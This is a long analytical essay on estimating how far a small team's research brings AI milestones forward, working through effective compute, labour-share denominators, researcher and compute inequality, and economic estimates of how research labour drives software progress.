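# Estimating how much a small contribution to AI research speeds up AI timelines

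## What does it mean to say that a project brought AI forward by a day?

A project's counterfactual speed-up is how much earlier a given AI milestone arrives because of the project, compared with a world where nobody did it and everyone else carried on. Suppose AI systems become able to run AI research without human help on 11 June, and that without a certain paper this would have happened on 12 June. The paper's counterfactual speed-up is then one day. Nobody can observe the world without the paper, so any such figure is an estimate.

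The people who want such estimates mostly work on AI safety, and they worry that their work also makes AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that would rate well. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, adopted it early as a way to teach AI complicated human preferences, and it turned out to be commercially valuable. The forum essay *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* treats this as normal for alignment work with direct applications. Even a very clever AI is useless if it ignores its user's wishes, so fixing that also improves the product.

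*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* objects to classifying techniques like RLHF as either "safety" or "capabilities". Most practical alignment techniques both shorten timelines somewhat and improve the chance of a good outcome somewhat, and the essay criticises RLHF for adding too much acceleration relative to the safety it provides. Calculating such a ratio requires a number for each effect, and days of speed-up can measure the acceleration. Halberstadt (2026) summarised the continuing debate in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* in November 2026. Critics hold that companies must align a model before they can deploy it, so practical alignment work removes an obstacle to deployment. Defenders hold that this work will let people safely use models a generation or two more advanced, and have them work on alignment.

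People who build public tools face the same problem. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the AI research group Forethought, recommends deliberately raising some capabilities through benchmarks and training methods that would make AI better at forecasting and weighing arguments. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that outsiders could bring helpful applications forward by weeks or months, and neglected ones perhaps by years. They concede that a benchmark built for one task can raise ability on others, and they leave to an appendix the question of whether speeding up applications could do harm by speeding up AI in general. Companies also consider acceleration, at least of their rivals. Before the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),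 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Whether a small team's effect on AI timelines is negligible depends on how many people do comparable work. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* sets some 300,000 AI workers against 300 in alignment, but counts only about 50 papers on robustness (keeping models reliable on unusual inputs) at ICML 2022, a large machine-learning conference. By that count, one good paper made up about a fiftieth of the subfield. The essay's rough guess is that effectively about ten people do the kind of robustness work that matters for superintelligent AI. With the relevant number anywhere between ten and 300,000, the common claim that a small team's work is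 negligible could be right or badly wrong. A commenter under *A note about differential technological development* asked for numbers because almost every action has some effect on AI timelines, and other considerations often far outweigh it.

### Level, rate and date

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, defines this as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If better software lets a developer do with 100 units of computing power what used to take 200, its effective compute has doubled on the same hardware. Software progress is the growth in effective compute that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods rather than more hardware. Epoch AI thinks better data plausibly explains most of what people have been calling algorithmic progress.

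*GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, warns that software may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones, and that effective compute does not distinguish between the two. A project might let a laptop do what only a data centre could do last year without bringing next year's capabilities any closer.

"This accelerated AI" can be a claim about the level of effective compute today, the rate at which it grows, or the arrival date, when AI reaches the milestone in question. A 1% gain shifts the arrival date by different amounts depending on whether it applies to the level or the growth rate, and on how long a faster rate lasts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a project that raises its level by 1% once puts AI about 1.6 days ahead of its old path. On a steady trend, AI stays 1.6 days ahead however distant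 the milestone. If a project instead makes progress 1% faster for one year, after which the old rate returns, AI ends that year 3.65 days ahead. If progress becomes 1% faster permanently, a milestone five years away arrives 18 days early, and one ten years away arrives 36 days early.

A project's head start at a given moment is the gap between the actual path of AI progress and the path it would have followed without the project. This gap can shrink over time, and only the part that lasts until the arrival date counts as a counterfactual speed-up.

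A temporary burst of faster progress can leave AI well ahead of its old trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. A tenfold increase would take 2.1 years at the threefold rate, so each year of the burst would put AI 1.1 years ahead of the old trend, even if the burst then ended.

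In real data, it is hard to tell a jump in level from a change of rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relays METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic, measured on an internal index, rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum note, replotted the index and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump at one large model, Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. A doubled rate adds a further year of head start for every year it lasts, while a jump adds its days only once. The result also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts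 to submit working code and no outside tools, where a single straight line fitted best.

### From an efficiency gain to days

For a one-off gain in level, the conversion into time is a division:

days gained = 365 × ln(efficiency gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

The calculation uses the natural logarithm, ln, because effective compute grows by multiplication, and logarithms turn steady multiplication into a straight line. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, its logarithm rises by ln 10, or 2.303, each year, which is 0.00631 a day. A technique that makes training 1% more efficient immediately adds ln 1.01, or 0.00995. Dividing 0.00995 by 0.00631 shows that AI is now where it would otherwise have been about 1.6 days later, before any discount for slow adoption, for other people's work or for the gain fading over time. By the same calculation, a technique that doubled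 efficiency would bring AI forward by about 110 days.

The tenfold annual growth figure is a round number. Published estimates for software alone range from 2–6 times a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) to as much as 60 times in *The Closing Window* (2026), and hardware growth is additional. The number of days gained varies less than these estimates because it depends on the logarithm of the growth factor. A 1% gain equals 3.3 days of progress at threefold annual growth and 0.9 days at sixtyfold.

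The same division works on any scale that changes at a steady rate over time. dprkay applies it to Anthropic's index, which has a trend of 29 points a year. On that trend, a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what look like two versions of the same model equals about three weeks.

This also means that a given improvement brings AI forward by fewer days when AI is progressing faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.001 would have brought AI forward by about 17 days at the old pace and a little over two days at the new one.

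The new pace may not be the right divisor. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, another pseudonymous note, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived together. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If it is true, the faster pace partly reflects a backlog, and dividing by it would understate how many days a technique brought AI forward.

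The size of the gain can also change with scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. A 1% gain measured on small models may therefore be larger or smaller in frontier models.

### Two routes to an estimate

Many projects have no measured efficiency gain to put into the formula. An estimator can then start from effort, which gives the labour route:

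speed-up = duration × s × q × e × w × f

- Duration is how long the contributor works.
- s, the share of effort, is the contributor's fraction of all research labour that moves frontier AI.
- q, relevance, is the fraction of the contributor's work that advances frontier capability at all.
- e, the labour elasticity, is the percentage rise in the rate of software progress from 1% more research labour.
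- w, the software fraction, is the fraction of total AI progress that comes from software progress.
- f, persistence, is the fraction of the head start that still remains at the arrival date.

Without the contributor, the labour behind frontier progress would fall by about s × q. Software progress would slow by e times that much, and AI progress as a whole by w times the slowdown in software. Multiplying by the duration gives the head start the contributor built up, and multiplying that by f gives the part that counts. A group with 1% of the world's relevant labour, working for a year, would bring AI forward by 3.65 days if every other factor equalled one.

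There are good reasons to put the other factors lower. Cotra points out that labour is only one input to software progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that software progress is only one input to capability. As for q, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) drafts a definition of capability work for use in regulation and concludes that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track what improves capabilities. The definition deliberately errs towards counting too much, whereas someone estimating a speed-up needs a best guess.

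Where a project has produced a definite method, the technique route is available:

speed-up = days from the conversion × chance of adoption × chance that nobody else supplies it in time × f

- The days from the conversion are what the method would be worth if frontier developers used it at once and nobody else had it coming.
- The chance of adoption is the probability that frontier developers do use it.
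- The chance that nobody else supplies it in time is the probability that the field would otherwise have gone without it for long enough to matter.
- f is persistence, exactly as in the labour route.

A hypothetical team of five people spends one year trying to make language models more reliable, then publishes one method. On the labour route, the team's contribution is five person-years of effort. An estimator needs to know how many people worldwide do comparable work and how much of the team's year was relevant to frontier capability, but not what the published method contains. On the technique route, the estimate depends not on the team's size but on how much training compute the method would save a frontier developer and who else was close to finding it.

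Both calculations estimate the same quantity, so adding them would count the year's work twice. They can disagree widely because the labour calculation assumes the team gets the field's average return on effort. Research results are rarely average, since most methods go unused and occasionally a small group finds something that everybody adopts.

### The choice of milestone

An estimate that a project brought AI forward by a day needs to specify which milestone arrives a day earlier. Estimates of delay, which are also measured in days, show how much the choice of milestone can matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports projections by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the wait would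 delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest forecasting model and estimated a 126-day delay to superintelligence. The wait applies to each new model and slows the loop in which AI improves AI, so the lag has more time to build up before a later milestone.

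Lifland also gives an example in which delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Weeks saved or lost inside a laboratory are therefore a poor guide to how much the arrival date shifts.

The five-person team's method can bring a milestone forward only if it is in use before the milestone would otherwise arrive. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. On that schedule, a method that takes a year to develop would come too late to bring superintelligence forward at all, while on a slower schedule it would have time to spread. The effect also depends on which abilities the milestone requires. Making models more reliable might noticeably hasten AI that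 runs research projects unsupervised for weeks, because small errors accumulate over that time, but do almost nothing to hasten AI that answers short questions for a person to check.

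## How large a share of AI research is one team?

In the labour route, an estimator divides the contributor's person-years of work by those of everyone whose work moved frontier AI over the same period, and treats the result as the contributor's share of that period's progress. If 10,000 people worldwide do such work, the five-person team's share of effort (s) in one year is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. With every other factor in the formula set to one, the team's year of work brings AI forward by 0.05% of 365 days, or about 4.4 hours.

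We know the team has five people, but the field's size of 10,000 is a guess. If the field has 1,000 people, the same year of work is worth 1.8 days. If it has 100,000, the work is worth 26 minutes. Either figure is defensible. The 1,000 might be the researchers who design the training methods of the few most advanced models. The 100,000 would include much of academic machine learning, the engineers who keep training clusters running, and people at smaller companies whose results the leading developers sometimes adopt.

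Dividing a team's headcount by the field's also assumes that every person-year produces the same amount of progress, regardless of who does the work or what equipment they use. That assumption is badly wrong for AI research, but the simple count is still the place to start.

### Counting people

*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month. The figures come from the company's updated filing to sell shares to the public. Dividing the total by three times the monthly average gives about 5,300 employees.

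Suppose half of the company's staff do research or engineering that advances frontier AI, and the whole field amounts to four companies of this size. The denominator is then about 10,600, so 10,000 is a sensible middle case. Both assumptions are guesses, not measurements. With a quarter of staff and three such companies, the denominator would be about 4,000. With three quarters of staff and ten companies, it would be about 40,000.

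Adding up staff numbers reported by different companies gives only an approximate total. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of these numbers, warns that they are not directly comparable. Its figure for Google covers the main AI division, so it may leave out some staff who work on AI elsewhere in the company. It may also leave out support staff, whereas OpenAI's figure includes many of them. Companies also differ in what work they outsource, so headcount is only a rough measure of how much labour a company pays for.

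Job advertisements don't show how large a team is. In its analysis of laboratories' job postings, Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or brand new. It also found an increase in postings concentrated in technical roles that help client companies deploy AI. Counting all "technical staff" as researchers would therefore include people who work on customers' software.

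Conference papers give a public record of researchers outside the companies, but many submissions concern problems with no connection to frontier models, and companies do not submit the training methods they keep secret. Suppose a large machine-learning conference receives 20,000 submissions (a round number for illustration), including one from the team. The team's share is 0.005%, a tenth of the middle case. If each paper has five authors and each author appears on two papers, there are 50,000 distinct authors, and the five team members are 0.01% of them. Adding up several conferences counts some papers more than once, because authors resubmit rejected papers elsewhere.

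### Counting money and computing power

Spending has an advantage over headcount because a company going public must report it. Suppose the team spends $1 million on pay and $100,000 on computing during its year.

Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $70 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This total covers much more than research. It includes the computing that serves paying customers and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. It also changes with prices. The total was $10.6 billion one quarter earlier, so a rival team with constant spending would have seen its share fall by two fifths in three months. Part of the rise came from computing power that Anthropic bought on short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices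 than under its multi-year contracts, and those higher prices would reduce the rival's share without making its contribution any smaller.

The best available figure for OpenAI is a year older. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentator's newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

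Anthropic, too, spends most of its money on computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its compute spending is now almost six times its pay bill. At fourfold annual growth, an outside team with a fixed computing budget loses three quarters of its share every year.

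Only some of that compute runs experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute use. Its sample form, filled in with illustrative numbers rather than a real company's, allots 64% to capabilities research and development, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research. If Anthropic divided its compute this way, it would be spending about $25 billion a year on compute for capabilities research.

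| Denominator | Size | The team's share | Speed-up with all other factors at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow headcount | 1,000 people | 0.5% | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic's whole staff | about 5,300 people | 0.09% | 8 hours |
| Middle headcount | 10,000 people | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| Anthropic's pay bill | $6.8 billion a year | 0.015% | 77 minutes |
| Wide headcount | 100,000 people | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
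| Submissions to one conference (assumed) | 20,000 papers | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | $34 billion | 0.003% | 17 minutes |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | $70 billion a year | 0.0016% | 8 minutes |
| Anthropic's compute for capability research (assumed split) | $25 billion a year | 0.0004% | 2 minutes |

The table's shares for the same five people doing the same work differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The company rows also overstate the team's share of the field, because each covers only one developer.

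In the formula, s should be the team's share of labour, because the labour elasticity, e, already accounts for labour being one input among several. Starting from a share of total spending, which is mostly computing, and then multiplying by e applies that discount twice. Of the money figures, only the pay bill measures labour. The team's share by pay is a sixth of its share by a count of Anthropic's staff, because an average Anthropic employee costs almost $1.3 million a year and a member of the team costs $200,000. The lower figure would be better if pay tracked research productivity, but pay at the laboratories also reflects a bidding war, and some people accept far less money to work on safety.

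### Unequal researchers

The best evidence on how unequal researchers are is a very small survey. For *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed friends who worked or had worked as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research at the company would go if everybody there were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guess of four times.

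Respondents thought that choosing experiments well would by itself make a 3.25-fold difference, which is nearly two thirds of this gap on a logarithmic scale. Choosing experiments includes having ideas, deciding which to test first and working out what the results mean. The rest of the gap, a little under twofold if the parts multiply, would come from coding and running the experiments.

A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that moving from today's mix of staff to a company made up entirely of the best people would capture half of the gain. Half is again measured on a multiplicative scale, which gives a factor of 2.5 (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). They gave this factor a 90% range of 1.25 to 5.

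We can use these answers to correct the head count. We first assume that people's contributions add up, which makes the average employee worth 2.5 median ones and the best worth 2.5 average ones. If all five team members are as good as the median employee of a leading laboratory, the team's share falls from 0.05% (five of 10,000 people) to 0.02%. If all five are as good as the best employee, it rises to 0.125%.

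Researchers' contributions probably do not simply add up, and allowing for that widens the range of estimates for the team's share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With compute held fixed, making progress 6.25 times as fast takes 6.25^(1/0.55), or about 28, times as much labour. By this conversion, one of the best researchers equals about 28 median ones, and the team's share could be from about 0.01% to 0.26%. The conversion is questionable because someone who picks better experiments gets more out of each unit of compute, and 28 people with ordinary judgement probably could not make up for that by working more hours.

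The survey is weak evidence because only eight friends answered it and the question was hypothetical. They compared whole companies rather than individuals, and a median employee at OpenAI or DeepMind has already passed a demanding selection process, so the survey doesn't show where an outside team would fall. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to differences in salary, and the extreme offers fit their view. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. An employer could be wrong about what such a person is worth, but it would be surprising if researchers actually differed little in value, and a plain head count treats them all as equally valuable.

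Counts of researchers also leave out the AI systems that now do some of the research, so any human team's share of the total labour is smaller than its share of researchers.

### Unequal equipment

An outside team has much less compute per person than a laboratory. If Anthropic spends $25 billion a year on compute for capability research, that is about $4.7 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The example team has $20,000 per member, about 236 times less.

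In the model with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, a person with 1/236 as much compute makes about 9% as much progress (236^−0.45). That would cut the team's 4.4 hours to just over 20 minutes. An estimator who makes this correction should then leave out e, because e describes workers who share the laboratories' compute and the corrected figure already describes a team that works separately.

The 9% is probably too low. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at a laboratory in which most of the compute goes into one big training run and the research teams divide up the rest. If those teams share only a fifth of the total, the gap in compute per person narrows to about 47 to one, and the outside team's output per person rises to 18% of a laboratory employee's. Outsiders also choose problems that they can study with the compute they have. In an informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite,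 six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for frontier researchers, whose work depends more on compute, and the model gives a similar 0.35.

More important, if an outside team publishes a method after testing it on small models, a frontier developer can test it on large ones at its own expense. The compute penalty then reduces how many ideas the team can try and how sure it can be of them, but not the eventual value of a good idea.

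### How much of the work counts

So far the team's work has counted as ordinary frontier research. But most people who ask for a speed-up figure do other work, such as safety research, testing what models can do, or building tools that help the public reason. The relevance factor, q, corrects for this.

The same standard has to apply to the denominator. Suppose someone divides by 100,000 because that many people work on machine learning, then multiplies by 0.1 because the team mostly works on safety. This discounts the team's irrelevant work but not everyone else's. If only a tenth of the 100,000 person-years matter to frontier capability, the right denominator is 10,000.

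One way to estimate q is to go through the team's year month by month and judge what each part of the work was useful for. The example team might spend four months building tests that show where language models are unreliable, four months developing a training method that reduces the failures, and four months on analysis and writing for other safety researchers. Counting only the method gives a q of one third. A developer could also train against the tests, and counting them as well raises q to two thirds. A stricter estimator might count only the part of the method that a developer with no interest in safety would have wanted, which could lower q to a tenth.

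The form of a project's output matters as much as its subject. Developers could use an evaluation with thousands of automatically scored tasks as a training environment, but they would find little to train on in one that a person grades by hand, once, to decide whether a model is safe to release. Likewise, a public-reasoning project that releases a large set of well-graded arguments might contribute something to the next model, while one that builds a website for checking arguments with an existing model contributes almost nothing.

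Companies' own accounts don't give a value for q. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the result for one week, when about 6% of research and development compute went to safety work. This figure measures what goes into safety work, but q would require knowing how much of that 6% also made models more capable.

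Definitions written for regulation fit even less well. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest rule would class everything an AI company does as capability work, which would set q to one. Their narrower proposal treats activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on companies' compute, where a small item barely affects the total. But applied to the five-person team, it would set q near zero regardless of what the team discovered, even though the estimator is meant to measure small contributions.

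To measure q properly, someone would have to pick a sample of safety projects before their results were known, track whether each was used in training frontier models, and estimate how good those models would have been without it. Nobody seems to have done this. The companies that could trace the projects' methods keep their own training methods secret, partly to avoid helping competitors. People also remember the projects that developers adopted and lose track of the ones that led nowhere.

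The argument for a low q is that people rarely achieve by accident what others are trying hard to achieve. A safety team chooses its problems for reasons other than improving capability, and it tests whether its methods make models behave better. Most research aimed at capability goes unused, so research with other aims should contribute even less to capability on average. This argument seems right for a typical project.

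The argument for a high q rests on a few exceptions, above all RLHF. Rare successes can dominate an average. Suppose one safety project in twenty becomes standard practice and contributes as much to capabilities as twenty average capability projects, while the other nineteen contribute nothing. The average safety project then contributes as much as the average capability project. Both numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If only one safety project in two hundred succeeded, the average safety project would contribute a tenth as much as the average capability project.

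For the example team, a q of about 0.3 seems reasonable, since customers pay for more reliable models and the team spent only part of the year on the training method. That reduces the 4.4 hours to about 80 minutes, before applying the formula's remaining factors. This estimate is suitable for someone who knows only how the team spent its time. Once somebody has tested the method, its measured effect is much better evidence than any average over safety projects.

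## How much faster does AI progress when research labour grows by one per cent?

The 80-minute estimate for the five-person team holds only if 1% more research labour produces 1% more progress. The labour elasticity, e, is the percentage by which progress actually speeds up when labour grows by 1%, so multiplying the estimate by e corrects it. If e were 0.5, a 1% larger workforce would speed up software progress by only 0.5%, and the estimate would fall to 40 minutes.

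Nobody has measured e directly, which would require giving extra researchers to some AI companies at random and comparing how fast each company's software improved. Estimates instead come from fitting a model from growth economics to historical records, or from asking AI researchers how progress would change with a very different workforce.

### The idea production function

Economists call the model the idea production function. In its usual form:

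growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research input)^λ × (efficiency already reached)^(−β)

Research input combines people's work with the computing power they use for experiments.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort makes efficiency grow twice as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter. Researchers working at the same time try the same ideas and wait for one another's results, so λ is probably below 1.

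The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort improves software half as fast once it is four times as efficient.

If research input rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes, the growth rate is multiplied by 1.01^λ. For such a small change, this is almost exactly 1 + 0.01λ, so growth is about λ per cent faster.

A team mostly adds people, however, and not computing power in proportion. A common way to separate the two is:

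research input = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

Here α (alpha) is labour's weight in research input. With compute fixed, 1% more labour raises research input by about α per cent, which raises growth by about λ × α per cent, so e = λ × α. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, which makes e 0.3.

β does not appear in e, because one team's extra work in a year uses up very few of the field's easy ideas. It matters over longer periods. If a steadily growing field became 1% larger for good, efficiency would at first grow λ per cent faster. The faster growth would use up easy ideas sooner, and growth would sink back to its old rate once efficiency stood about λ/β per cent above its old path. Economists who ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without new hardware need the ratio λ/β, and most published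 estimates were made for them. Someone who contributes for a year needs λ and α.

### Why λ is hard to measure

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the rate of progress across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

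Each researcher now achieves far less, but we can't tell why from the figures. If λ is 1, chip improvements have become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 18 times larger supplies only 4.2 times the effective effort, so improvements have become 4.2 times harder to find, and crowding explains the rest of the fall in output per researcher. Both values of λ fit the record equally well, but e would be twice as large if λ were 1.

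*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that this problem is general. When efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, growth in research input must exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The two growth rates therefore determine only the ratio λ/β. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, which puts λ/β at about 0.27. Those rates are consistent with a λ of 1 and a β of 3.7, or with a λ of 0.3 and a β of 1.1.

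Fluctuations around the trend could in principle separate the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues tried this with the US data that Bloom and colleagues had used. Research input and productivity moved together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error above 0.8, and the data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that researchers have no effect on productivity. The estimate is this imprecise because the data cannot separate the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so it is not evidence that research is useless. Erdil and colleagues also doubt that the input measure, spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of male graduates, captures the research that raises productivity.

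Chess software gives a cleaner result. Volunteers improve the open-source chess engine Stockfish by testing changes on a shared network, and the number of tests per day rose and fell enough to estimate the two exponents separately. From 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, both with standard errors below 0.1. But the input is the number of tests, which is closer to compute than to research labour. Volunteers may also have run more tests whenever a promising idea turned up, in which case progress partly caused the testing.

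Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run growth rate for each of four other kinds of software, so they relied heavily on prior assumptions. Their median estimate of λ for computer vision was 1.41, with a 90% range from 0.29 to 6. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the effort more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025) call such values unrealistic in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and say that the data are too limited to estimate the separate exponents well.

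Ho and Whitfill estimate only the ratio λ/β. After late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the ratio is about 0.95. They note that this omits academic research that OpenAI drew on.

| Estimate | Research input | λ | β | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
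| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | Research spending adjusted for wages | 1 (assumed) | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | The same | 1.33 (very uncertain) | 5.4 (very uncertain) | 0.25 |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests per day | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 (0.29–6) | 0.99 (0.22–4.1) | 1.44 (0.82–2.4) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | – | – | 0.95 |
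| Forethought, AI software | Judgement from several sources | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

Only the chess estimate of λ is at all precise. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older studies of whole economies, whose estimates of the exponent on research input range from 0.10 to 0.85. Several of these studies count patents as ideas, and a change in patent law can alter the count without any change in research.

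Even the ratio is uncertain for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that compute and software improved together, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only with larger computers. The estimate also depends on who counts as a researcher, as does the team's share of effort.

Forethought therefore chose a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for e by judgement, with a median of 0.3. It estimates that thirty times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), while the same number of researchers thinking thirty times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5), because they would not get in one another's way. A new team adds people, so the lower exponent applies.

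### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The dispute over labour's weight, α, is about whether AI research is short of ideas or of computers to test them on.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined a company that had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If half of recent progress came from software, their guesses imply that software progress would be 3 to 39 times as fast, and that e would average between 0.16 and 0.54 over the whole increase.

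Most of the five thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments already had to wait for machines. They also thought careful staff could work around the shortage by catching subtle mistakes before a run, stopping hopeless runs early and testing more ideas on small models.

Small tests can mislead, though. One interviewee suggested that RLHF might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on their larger successors. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) describes research that supports this worry, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to discover and validate.

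A thought experiment, which Forethought credits Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland with exploring, supports a higher value of e. Suppose the frontier companies kept their computers but had 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If such a slow company would fall far behind a normal one, labour must matter a good deal, and more of it should help. With Forethought's exponents, the slow company would progress at about a fifteenth of the normal pace. If e were close to zero, it would do nearly as well as the normal company.

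One reply is that today's research methods are adapted to today's mix of people and computers. A company that had always had slow staff and plentiful computers would have automated more of its work, so it would lose less than a normal company that suddenly lost its staff. Another reply is that good planning may already have captured most of what extra thought can add. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence if the benefits of more labour ran out at exactly the present size of the workforce.

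Economists express the disagreement through the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast progress can go, however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing would imply. If AI research had the same σ, and labour and compute had equal weight, even unlimited labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold.

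Forethought doubts that the manufacturing figure applies to AI research. Manufacturing studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and substitution becomes easier over longer periods, as firms reorganise. Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and so get bigger as the models do. Forethought replies that the world can run far fewer of these than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The research workforce also grew in that time and may have made up for the missing experiments, but that would mean people can at least partly substitute for experiments.

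### Two attempts with data from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at AI companies, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can replace people, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

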